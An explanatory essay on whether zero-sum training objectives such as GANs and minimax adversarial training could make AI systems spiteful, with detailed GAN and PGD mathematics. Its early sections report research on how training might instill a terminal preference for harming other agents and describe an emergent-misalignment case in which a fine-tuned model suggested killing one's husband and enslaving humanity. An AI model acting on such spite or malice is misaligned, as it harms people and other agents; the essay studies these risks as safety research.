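# Zero-sum training objectives with no harmed agent: GANs, minimax robustness and game-theoretic preference learning

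## What makes a training objective zero-sum, and what would count as spite?

Developers train a machine-learning system by repeatedly adjusting it to improve a score. In most methods, the score measures how well one system does at one task. In some methods, two components have opposing scores, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. This is called a zero-sum game. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images and other data, have this form. So do adversarial training, which makes classifiers harder to fool, and Nash-style preference learning, which tunes language models on comparisons between pairs of answers.

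Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have asked whether zero-sum training could leave a system with a lasting desire to harm others. If a system does better in training whenever an opponent does worse, it may come to value the opponent's loss. Yet engineers have used zero-sum objectives for years, including to train image generators, and no one has described those generators as spiteful. How strongly this counts against the concern depends on what "zero-sum" and "spite" mean, and on how a training objective relates to the trained system's behavior.

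### Training on a loss

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. To train it, developers choose a loss L(θ), a number that is high when the network does badly at the task. Gradient descent then computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

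Here η is the step size, and the procedure repeats the step many times. The rule uses only the loss and its slope, so it is the same whether the loss measures misread photographs or lost chess games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of interaction among AI systems, calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in building today's most powerful systems, meaning that it is the main influence on which characteristics last through training.

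A two-sided objective needs a second set of parameters, φ, and a single function V(θ, φ). Training updates θ to lower V and φ to raise it. The usual notation is min_θ max_φ V(θ, φ), which also describes a game.

### Matching pennies

In game theory, a player is whatever chooses one of the variables. It may be a person, a network, a search procedure or a formula, and it need not be an agent. A payoff is the number a player's choice serves to raise, and a loss is a payoff with its sign reversed. *Game Theory Week 1* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) uses matching pennies as its standard zero-sum example. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, player 1 takes both coins, and otherwise player 2 does. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

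| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The game is zero-sum because the payoffs in every cell add to zero. In a constant-sum game, they add to the same number c in every cell, so u₁ + u₂ = c. If a bystander gave each player a penny before the start, the winner would end with 2 and the loser with 0, for a constant sum of 2, and neither player would have a reason to play differently. Subtracting the constant gives back the zero-sum game, so writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

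A zero sum guarantees that one side's gain comes at the other's expense only if the game has exactly two players. Jackson and colleagues point out that any game becomes zero-sum if you add a dummy player whose actions affect nobody and whose payoff brings the total to zero. For example, two drivers deciding which side of the road to use have no conflict of interest. If their payoffs total 2 when they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, adding a dummy who "loses" 2 each time they choose the same side makes the game zero-sum.

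No single choice in matching pennies is safe. In each of the four cells the loser would have done better by turning the coin over, so the players have to randomize. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Adding up the four cells, each weighted by its probability, gives player 1 an expected payoff of

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and player 2 the same quantity with a minus sign. At q = ½ the second bracket is zero, and player 1 gets zero whatever p is. At p = ½ the same holds for player 2. With both at one half, neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium; the course notes of UC Riverside reach the fifty-fifty result in the same way.

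Minimax reasoning gives the same answer. A minimax player minimizes the largest loss the other player can cause. For a given p, player 1's largest average loss is |2p − 1|, which is smallest at p = ½. UC Riverside's *Game Theory (Part 15)* describes the equivalent "maximin" strategy, which assumes that the opponent will minimize one's expected payoff. According to the notes, this assumption is sensible in a zero-sum game because an opponent who is only trying to win has the same effect.

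In a two-player zero-sum game, u₂ = −u₁, so raising one's own payoff and lowering the opponent's require the same actions. You therefore can't tell from a player's actions whether it is greedy or spiteful. The sign structure of the objective is this minus sign, considered apart from what the payoffs measure.

### What spite is

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes the case for taking spite in AI seriously and defines it as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". "Terminal" means that the agent values the frustration for its own sake, so punishing someone to deter future offenders is not spite, however harsh the punishment. An agent with generalized spite values frustrating others in general. A vengeful agent values it only when the others have wronged it or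 broken a norm, and an agent with group-specific spite values it only when they belong to a certain group.

Behavioral scientists make the same distinction. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) contrasts two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. When a partner had more food, capuchin monkeys were equally likely to take away its access no matter how it had got the food. The act was the same in both experiments, so the researchers had to rely on how its frequency varied across conditions to interpret it as punishment in the chimpanzees and spite in the capuchins.

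The same kind of test would separate greed from malice in matching pennies if the game were changed to let player 2 choose between receiving a penny while player 1 loses nothing and receiving a penny while player 1 loses one. A player who cares only about their own pennies is indifferent. A spiteful player picks the second option, and might pay a little for it. That option is a harming action because it makes another party worse off and the player could avoid it. Ordinary matching pennies doesn't offer this choice, because one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

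### Objective, behavior, disposition

A system's training objective, behavior and dispositions are different things, but discussions of zero-sum training easily confuse them. The training objective is the formula whose value the training procedure improves, and developers can find it in their code. Behavior is what the system does in the situations it meets in training. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike those in training. For example, a chess program trained to win has a zero-sum objective, and its behavior includes capturing queens. Neither fact determines whether it would hurt somebody for no gain if given the chance, and a program that outputs only chess moves never gets that chance.

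Macé and colleagues distinguish the outer objective, which training selects for, from the inner objective, which the resulting agent itself pursues. Spite, on their account, is a property of the inner objective. How the outer objective shapes the inner one is poorly understood. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that current techniques seem to shape behavior reliably in the kinds of situations that training covers, but treats behavior in other situations as the hard part.

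A disposition learned in one task can spread to unrelated ones. In a well-known case described by Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers further trained a language model on sloppy computer code. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when asked what to do when bored, or for its opinion on AI and humans, its suggestions included taking expired medication, killing one's husband and enslaving humanity. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. The training had no opponent and no loss with its sign flipped, so malicious conduct can arise without a zero-sum objective. Whether a zero-sum objective can itself produce malice is still an open question.

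The payoffs of a game also don't determine how a given system will play it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had populations of language models play a repeated social dilemma under the same rules over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated around 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout, while GPT-4 populations began near 70 percent and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60 percent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* attributes the difference to tendencies the models already had.

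### Four routes to a spiteful system

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce a spiteful inner objective.

One route is spite as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses to hurt them, they give way to its demands, and training then rewards whatever made them believe it. A reader commenting on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* objected that spite used in this way is a means and therefore not terminal. But the preference is still terminal for the agent, which simply acts on it, even though selection keeps it because of its effects on others. This route only works if others can observe the preference. In the evolutionary models that the post draws on, such preferences do not spread otherwise.

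A system may also learn spite by imitation. If it is trained to copy people who retaliate even when it does them no good, it may pick up both the retaliation and the motive. Spite may also come from a failure of generalization. Human vengefulness is a possible example. It probably began as deterrence, yet people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

The remaining route to spite, and the one relevant to zero-sum objectives, is that spite can be a direct proxy for reward. Suppose a developer trains several agents together and keeps the one with the highest fitness. An agent can improve its chance of selection by raising its own fitness or lowering the others', so harming them helps it even if the harm doesn't change how they behave. An agent that simply valued harming its rivals would score well, and training might produce such an agent.

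In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to make their opponent lose 100 points, undetected and at no loss to themselves. A player has no reason to do this if prizes depend on its own points, but if prizes depend on rank, it should always do it, even at a small loss to its own score. With two entrants, the rank-based contest is fully zero-sum. The incentive weakens as the number of entrants grows, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival, although two front-runners who can recognize each other are again in a zero-sum game. Oesterheld guesses that the effect was small in most real Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, because entrants had few ways to hurt others at little loss to themselves.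 His example concerns an entrant's incentives within the tournament, and leaves open whether a trained system would carry the habit into other settings.

In an appendix comparing AI training with human evolution, Macé and colleagues suggest that including many zero-sum games in the training mix could create pressure toward generalized spite, because minimizing the others' reward is a direct proxy for playing optimally in all of those games. The argument depends largely on the number of games. A system trained on one game can learn the good moves for that game without needing any attitude toward its opponent. A system trained on a hundred different games has no common moves to learn, but making the other side do worse works in all of them.

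The same three researchers, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, had already built a similar formal model in a 2022 paper on the evolution of preferences about other agents' success, published in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications*. The model assumes a penalty for complicated strategies. In a single game, selection favored a simple fixed action. Across several games, acting on preferences about others became a stable strategy if the penalty for having a separate rule for each game was large enough. It is a model of evolution and contains no neural network, and the preferences it covers include altruism. It supports the idea that playing a variety of games favors general motives over memorized moves, but it gives no reason to think that "make the other side do worse" would beat the equally general "make my own side do better", which fits every zero-sum game just as well.

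How a proxy would become a lasting goal depends on facts about training that nobody has established. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. Early habits may persist, in which case a rule learned at the start, such as "harm other agents in these circumstances", could become part of the final goal. Or early training may leave no lasting trace, so that the final goal depends only on the optimum of the loss and the kinds of solution that networks favor. A system that adopted an adversarial objective as its own goal might then be spiteful because training had succeeded. They would count it as evidence against their view if networks, even after long training in mixed-motive games, formed no proxies that depend on representing whether other agents' preferences are satisfied.

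Macé and colleagues base their remedies on these routes to spite. Developers could select agents on absolute rather than relative performance, add some reward for benefiting others, or search for inputs that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful responses. They could also filter vindictive examples out of human data and replace zero-sum games with tasks that build the same skills, except where a safety method depends on the contest, as in Debate, where two AI systems argue against each other. For tournaments, Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, letting each entrant play only members of the other group, and ranking it only within its own. No entrant is then ranked against an opponent it can hurt, but each has about half as many opponents. Macé and colleagues warn that if spite is removed from an AI that shares human values, rivals may offer it worse terms. They expect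 this effect to be small, and judge the overall effort to reduce spite only moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

### The counterexample argument

Against the idea that a minus sign breeds malice, the existing zero-sum methods supply an obvious reply. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Some training objectives in common use are zero-sum, among them those of GANs, adversarial training and Nash-style preference learning.
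2. The components trained on these objectives show no spite.
3. If the sign structure of an objective were enough by itself to instill spite, every component trained on such an objective would have it.
4. So the sign structure is not enough by itself.

The argument is valid, and it depends mainly on its second step. A defender of the original worry can accept that step and still hold the worry. A network that turns random numbers into pictures may show no spite because, like a thermostat, it cannot represent another party, let alone what that party wants. Whether the example is evidence about more capable systems depends on which claim it is meant to refute, and people make at least three.

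The sufficiency thesis holds that the sign is enough by itself, whatever the learner. One clean counterexample would sink it.

According to the capable-learner thesis, giving the players' payoffs opposite signs is enough to produce spite in a learner that can represent other agents' preferences. Image generators can't test this claim if they lack that ability. A proper test would give zero-sum training to a system that clearly has it, then observe what the system does when it could hurt someone and gain nothing.

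According to the contribution thesis, the sign is one of several causes and makes spite more likely when other conditions are also present. Macé and colleagues write of "pressures" and of what "could" happen, so their claim is of this kind. Single counterexamples cannot refute it, just as one healthy smoker does not refute the link between smoking and cancer. Testing it requires training the same learner on the same tasks twice, once with payoffs that depend on beating others and once with payoffs that depend on absolute performance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict among the questions that "remain largely unanswered".

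Another commenter noted, when Macé and colleagues wrote, that language models went through no phase of competition with other agents, so the parallel with human evolution did not yet apply to them. That has changed with methods such as *SPIRAL*, which trains language models on zero-sum games against improving copies of themselves to improve their reasoning. Researchers have also begun to study spite. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 for a 2025–2026 project on how models acquire goals concerning other agents, including spite. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that its staff investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games generalizes to spitefulness, and lists the work as unpublished. The Center's selected publications, with entries as late as February 2026, include no paper on it.

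## How does a GAN set two networks against each other, and what does each learn?

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks. The generator produces artificial examples of data, such as photographs of bedrooms. The discriminator receives both real and artificial examples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart, and adjusts the generator to make that harder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as a zero-sum game, in which the generator's objective is the discriminator's with a minus sign in front. The method is therefore a counterexample to the idea that such a minus sign produces malice. The version that became standard in practice is not zero-sum, and comparing the two versions helps to show what the minus sign does.

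### One training step

The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers, called the noise, z, and outputs a sample, G(z). In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) used 100 random numbers to generate each picture of 64 by 64 pixels. New noise gives a new picture, so the generator defines a probability distribution over pictures, p_G. The developers want p_G to match the distribution of the real data, p_data.

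One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of noise and run it through the generator to get a batch of fakes. Draw an equally large batch of real examples from the training data.
2. Run both batches through the discriminator, D, which gives every example a score between 0 and 1.
3. Move the discriminator's parameters φ a small step in the direction that raises the scores of real examples and lowers those of fakes.
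4. Draw fresh noise, generate new fakes and score them. Move the generator's parameters θ a small step in the direction that raises these scores, leaving φ as it is.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator updates per generator update but used one in their experiments, which took the least computation. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, the written version of a talk on GANs, Goodfellow (2017) preferred to update both networks simultaneously, with one step each.

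The generator never receives a real picture and learns about real pictures only through the discriminator. The training procedure computes how the discriminator's score would change if each pixel of a fake became slightly lighter or darker, and how each of the generator's parameters θ affects that pixel. Multiplying the two and summing over all the pixels gives the gradient for θ.

### What the game measures

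The function that the two networks contest is

V(θ, φ) = average of log D(x) over real examples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise z

with natural logarithms. A discriminator that scored every real example 1 and every fake 0 would make both terms zero, the highest value V can have. Mistakes make V negative. The discriminator's payoff is V and the generator's is −V. The first term doesn't contain θ, so the generator's gradient comes from the second term alone.

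To find the best discriminator against a fixed generator, take one possible example x. It turns up among the real examples with probability p_data(x) and among the fakes with probability p_G(x), so it contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. The discriminator's only choice here is the number D(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_G(x)/(1 − D(x)), and hence

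D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

This is just the chance that x is real when half of the examples are real and half are fake.

Goodfellow and colleagues then put D* back into V to see what the generator is up against. Let m = (p_data + p_G)/2 be the equal mixture of the two distributions. The denominator in D* is 2m, and the 2 contributes −log 2 to each of the two terms. What remains has the form of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average under p of log(p/q) and measures how far q is from p:

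V = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_G‖m)

Half the sum of these two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, so

V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_G)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a generator that always faces the best discriminator does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly. At that point D* is ½ for every example and V is −log 4, about −1.386. The discriminator can then do no better than a coin toss, as with a player at the equilibrium of matching pennies. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, the divergence reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.693, and V is zero.

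### A world with two outcomes

Suppose the data have only two possible values, A and B, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The generator starts out producing each half the time. The best discriminator scores A at 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 and B at 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The value of the game is then

0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 ≈ −1.285

which is 0.101 above the equilibrium value of −1.386. Half of that gap, about 0.051, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The table gives the same quantities for other generators, each against its best discriminator.

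| Generator's probability of A | Score of A | Score of B | Value V | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.167 | −0.541 | 0.423 |
| 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | −1.285 | 0.051 |
| 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.333 | −1.338 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 1 | −1.237 | 0.075 |

From 0.5, the generator can lower V by producing A more often, because A has the higher score. At 0.6 the divergence has already halved. But the discriminator has to update its scores as the generator changes. If the scores stayed at 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B, producing A would always lower V more than producing B, and the generator would shift until it produced only A. As the last row shows, this is further from the data than the starting point. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it can map too much of its noise to the same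 output. This failure is usually called mode collapse.

The example adjusts probabilities directly, as the theory does. A GAN trained by ordinary backpropagation needs outputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixel brightness, and Goodfellow notes that its generator can't produce discrete values. This makes it hard to train language models as GANs, since words are discrete.

### The minus sign in the generator's gradient

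In the code, the conflict between the two networks is a single change of sign. Balduzzi (2015), in *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, describes a GAN as a game between a Forger (the generator) and a Curator (the discriminator) and traces how gradients pass between them. Backpropagation works backward from the final score, layer by layer. In a single network with one objective, every layer receives its gradient with the same sign, but in a GAN the gradient changes sign as it passes from the discriminator to the generator. Balduzzi attributes the minus sign to the adversarial relationship, because the two networks don't optimize the same objective.

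The two-outcome table shows that without the minus sign, both networks would move to raise V. Starting from 0.5, the generator would produce A less and less often until it produced only B, the outcome that is rare in the data, and V would climb to −0.541. The discriminator would score well because the fakes would be so unlike the data, but the generator would be useless. The minus sign makes the generator follow the same gradient in the opposite direction, which reduces the difference between the fakes and the data.

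### The loss that made GANs work

Early in training the fakes are poor, and the discriminator scores them close to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the generator then has very little gradient to learn from. The discriminator's last layer computes a logit a, which can be any real number, and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The generator's loss in the zero-sum game is log(1 − D), and its slope with respect to the logit is −D. The gradient is therefore weakest for the worst fakes, and at D = 0.01 the slope is only −0.01.

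Their remedy was to have the generator minimize −log D instead. The slope is now −(1 − D).

| Score of the fake | Slope with zero-sum loss | Slope with −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 |

Both slopes are negative at every score, so both losses push the logit up. At a score of 0.01, the second loss pushes 99 times as hard. A loss saturates when it becomes too flat to give a useful gradient, so the replacement is called the non-saturating loss. Goodfellow's tutorial multiplies every loss by ½, which halves all of these numbers without changing their ratio.

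For a single fake, the zero-sum and non-saturating losses give the generator gradients that point in the same direction and differ only in size. In a batch, the generator's update is a sum over fakes, and the two losses weight them differently. If two fakes score 0.01 and 0.5, the worse one gets about 2 percent of the weight under the zero-sum loss and about 66 percent under the non-saturating loss. The two losses can therefore move the parameters in different directions, even though both push each fake's score upward.

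With this change, as Goodfellow points out in his tutorial, the game is no longer zero-sum, and no single value function describes it. In the two-outcome example, the discriminator's payoff starts at −1.285 and the generator's new payoff, the average of log D over its fakes, starts at −0.869, for a total of −2.154. At equilibrium the payoffs are −1.386 and −0.693, for a total of −2.079. Since the total changes, the game isn't constant-sum either.

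In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, including Goodfellow, checked published code to see which loss people had been using. The code for the 2014 paper contained both losses, but the settings for its published experiments selected the non-saturating one. Two influential later codebases contained only the non-saturating loss. This affects the first step of the counterexample argument, which lists GANs among the zero-sum objectives in common use. The GAN in the theorems and some variants are zero-sum, but the GAN that produced most of the early pictures was not.

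Replacing the generator's zero-sum loss with the non-saturating loss also tests whether the zero-sum form matters, because it keeps the networks, the data and the equilibrium, and removes only the exact cancellation of payoffs. If that cancellation made a generator hostile in some way, a generator trained with the non-saturating loss should lack that hostility. The only known differences are in how quickly the generator learns and which fakes it learns from. Both losses reward the generator for producing fakes that the discriminator scores highly.

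However, this test is narrow. The substitution means the game is no longer zero-sum, but the networks are still opposed over the score of every fake, because the discriminator's update lowers it and the generator's raises it. The comparison is evidence against the sufficiency thesis but has little bearing on more capable systems.

The original 2014 loss was hard to train with because its slope flattens when the fakes are bad, not because the game was zero-sum. The Wasserstein GAN, a variant from 2017, lets the discriminator output any number instead of a probability, and V becomes the average score of real examples minus the average score of fakes. The generator's payoff is exactly −V, so the game is still zero-sum. V's slope with respect to a fake's score is −1 however bad the fake is, so the generator's training signal doesn't fade. In tests by Fedus and colleagues on simple artificial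 data, this game was less sensitive to the choice of settings than the plain non-saturating one.

### Does training follow the divergence?

The link between the GAN game and the Jensen–Shannon divergence holds when the discriminator is optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution, p_G, converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training can adjust p_G directly. In practice, training adjusts the generator's parameters instead, and keeps the discriminator only near its optimum.

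Another difficulty is that the distributions of real and fake pictures may not overlap early in training, because each occupies only a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels. The divergence is then log 2 however near or far the fakes are, so its slope is zero and following it would not improve them. For this reason, other researchers had argued that what they called the traditional GAN was unsuited to such data.

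Fedus and colleagues placed the data on a straight line in a high-dimensional space and started the generator on a parallel line, so the two had no point in common. A method that minimized the Jensen–Shannon divergence would fail here, but the non-saturating GAN moved its line onto the data. The discriminator's scores for the fakes were nearly flat, but the slope of −log D is close to its maximum when the score is low, which magnified the small differences that remained. However, the fit got worse in higher dimensions, and 100 discriminator updates per generator update did worse than one, five or ten.

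Fedus and colleagues also tested a gradient penalty, which penalizes the discriminator when its score changes too steeply between nearby examples. The penalty was originally justified by the particular distance that Wasserstein GANs minimize. That justification doesn't apply to non-saturating GANs, but the penalty helped them too, on both artificial data and photographs. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the divergence describes where training ends but explains little about how it gets there, because a GAN approaches a Nash equilibrium without necessarily reducing any particular divergence at each step.

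Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, doubt that training ends at an equilibrium. They argue that a discriminator that can compute any function can perfectly separate a finite set of real pictures from the fakes by recognizing each real one. A divergence that places no limits on the discriminator is then at its maximum whether the generator is good or bad. Developers can prevent this by restricting how fast the score may change between similar pictures, but they then need a measure of similarity. The usual measure, the distance between pixel values, matches human perception poorly. In either case, the divergence can't explain why the pictures look good.

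Their explanation is that training both networks at once stabilizes states that training only one would leave. A game with two numbers illustrates this. One player picks x to minimize x² + 10xy + y², and the other picks y to maximize it. If x stays fixed, y goes to infinity. If both move at once, with step sizes of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, they spiral in to (0, 0), even though y = 0 is the maximizer's worst choice when x = 0. With equal step sizes of 0.03 they drift away from (0, 0), and they do so rapidly if the maximizer takes the larger steps.

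Schäfer and colleagues looked for the same effect in a GAN trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They stopped training when the fakes looked good, then trained only the discriminator. Its loss fell almost to zero, so the two networks had not been at an equilibrium. When they trained both networks from the same point, the losses stayed roughly stable. A few updates to the generator were also enough to raise the overtrained discriminator's loss sharply.

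They describe this as a conflict in which a player can "punish" a move with a "counterattack", and the discriminator holds back to avoid one. In the two-number game, the players are x and y, and the retaliation is the term 10xy. When y moves, the slope for x changes, so x moves, and that changes the slope for y. No part of the system represents the other side's interests or keeps track of what it did. Coupled gradient steps alone can produce behavior that looks like deterrence.

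To strengthen the effect, they used competitive gradient descent, an optimizer that computes each update as the equilibrium of a small local game, taking into account how the other player's move will change the result. This anticipation is part of the update rule, and neither network receives information about its opponent as input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, this optimizer with the Wasserstein loss and no penalties achieved the highest inception score, an automatic measure of picture quality, of all the combinations they tried, but it was considerably slower than a good conventional setup. With the original zero-sum loss, training broke down completely under the widely used optimizer Adam. Under competitive gradient descent, it worked in most settings and was erratic only with little or no regularization. This is further evidence that a zero-sum objective doesn't by itself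 prevent training.

Their account of how stability relates to picture quality is less certain. It rests on the hypothesis that a discriminator learns to detect visually obvious flaws faster than subtle ones, so competition preserves the generators whose flaws take longest to find. To support this, they trained new discriminators against generators of varying quality and found that the discriminators improved more slowly against the better generators. They leave a thorough test to others. The higher scores on CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis, but a better optimizer might raise scores for other reasons.

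### Police or teacher

The best-known analogy for a GAN comes from the 2014 paper, which compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition improves both until the fake money is indistinguishable from real money. Goodfellow repeats the analogy in his tutorial, but adds that we can equally think of the two networks as cooperative. The discriminator estimates how the real and generated distributions differ and freely shares the result with the generator, which makes it "more like a teacher". Fedus and colleagues likewise introduce the discriminator as a teacher that provides the training signal.

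Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives p_data/p_G, the ratio of real to generated probability. In the two-outcome example, this ratio is 0.615/0.385 = 1.6 for A and 0.286/0.714 = 0.4 for B. The generator should therefore produce A 1.6 times as often as it does now and B 0.4 times as often, which changes its probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. Unlike police pursuing counterfeiters, the discriminator gives the generator the information it needs to improve its fakes, including what to change and by how much.

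Goodfellow remarks that the cooperative view had not changed the mathematics. The cooperative and adversarial descriptions fit the same equations and updates, so the word "adversarial" is no evidence about what the networks are like. A more recent preprint, *Cooperate or Compete* (2022), does change the procedure. After each batch, it updates only the network whose performance has dropped. It treats skipping the stronger network's update as cooperation in an infinitely repeated game, and reports that both networks learn faster and perform better.

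### What the trained networks contain

Radford and colleagues examined the networks they had trained on about three million pictures of bedrooms. Some units in the discriminator's last convolutional layer responded to typical parts of a bedroom, such as beds and windows, although the training data had no labels for either. The researchers then drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated pictures, found the 200 feature maps inside the generator that best predicted a window, and switched them off. The generator mostly stopped producing windows and put other objects in their place.

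The noise inputs also had structure. Moving gradually from one input to another changed one bedroom smoothly into another, and in one sequence a giant window slowly appeared in a windowless room. In a generator trained on faces, adding and subtracting averaged inputs changed visual features predictably. The researchers found information about rooms and faces in both the generator and the discriminator. They weren't looking for a representation of the opponent, so their work doesn't rule one out, but generating and recognizing such images is enough to explain everything they describe.

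The discriminator's features are also useful for tasks besides detecting fakes. Radford and colleagues trained a GAN on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then used only the discriminator to turn each CIFAR-10 picture into a list of 28,672 numbers. A simple linear classifier trained on these lists chose the correct category out of ten for 82.8 percent of the pictures, although the GAN had never trained on CIFAR-10. The best clustering-based method reached 82.0 percent, and a network trained on altered copies of selected pictures reached 84.3 percent. On photographs of house numbers, with only 1,000 of them labeled, the discriminator's features gave a test error of 22.48 percent. A network of the same design that learned from the labels alone had a validation error of 28.87 percent.

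Later work got better features from an encoder, a third network trained alongside the other two. The encoder does the generator's job in reverse, turning a picture into a list of numbers like the noise. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, reports that classifiers made fewer errors with the encoder's features. Donahue and Simonyan (2019) applied this idea on a larger scale in *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning*, with a system named BigBiGAN. Its discriminator receives pairs, each a picture and a list of numbers. Some pairs contain a real picture and the encoder's numbers for it, while others contain noise and the picture the generator made from it. The encoder and the generator train together to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

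A linear classifier on the encoder's features identified 61.3 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, about equal to the best label-free methods of 2019. Cutting the generator's capacity to a third lowered the accuracy of a smaller version of the system from 48.1 to 43.6 percent. When Donahue and Simonyan ran a photograph through the encoder and then the generator, a dog often came back as a different dog of similar appearance, facing the same way. The encoder had kept the kind of object but lost much of the detail. The reusable features in this system come from the side that trains to deceive the discriminator, whereas in the earlier one they came from the discriminator, so networks on either side of the game can learn features that are useful elsewhere.

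Generators have been used for tasks where one input has many acceptable outputs. Goodfellow's tutorial lists enlarging low-resolution photographs, turning sketches into pictures and aerial photographs into maps, and predicting the next frame of a video. A network trained to minimize the average squared error tends to output a blend of the possible answers. In one experiment with a video of a rotating head, the predicted frame had blurred eyes and almost no ears. Adding a GAN loss made the frame sharp, because the discriminator accepts any realistic frame but rejects a blend.

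More recent work puts already trained weights into GANs as well as taking them out. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Generative Adversarial Networks with Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a common practice for small datasets: developers reuse a discriminator from an earlier GAN, keeping the first layers, which respond to edges and textures, and retraining the later ones. For its own experiments, the paper instead used a modified ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier trained on labeled photographs without an opponent, as the discriminator and retrained all its layers.

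Researchers now look for reusable features in other image generators too. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, lists methods that use the internal features of diffusion models to classify pictures, label every pixel or estimate depth. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures without an opposing network, so such features can arise with or without a contest between networks.

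## Who is the adversary in minimax robustness training?

An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture to one of several categories. Classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often fail on adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny, deliberately chosen alterations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a well-known classifier's answer by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The main defense is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered pictures.

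Like the original GAN, adversarial training has a minimax objective, but it usually involves only one network. The adversary is a short search that starts over for each picture.

### A search inside the training loop

The standard objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min_θ average over examples (x, y) of [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

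Here x is a picture, y its correct label and δ a change to the picture. S is the set of permitted changes, usually those that alter each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The player that chooses δ has L as its payoff and the classifier has −L, so the game is zero-sum.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pictures with their labels.
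2. Start each picture at a random point within the permitted changes. Compute how the loss would respond to each pixel, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any pixel that has gone beyond ε. Repeat a few times.
3. Take an ordinary gradient descent step on θ, using the altered pictures and their original labels.

The search in step 2 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and allowed a total change of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale of digital images.

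Step 3 needs justification because the worst δ depends on θ, so a change in θ could reduce the loss on this δ but increase it on another. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that for smooth functions the ordinary gradient at the worst δ also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because they aren't smooth everywhere and the search finds only an approximate worst case, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

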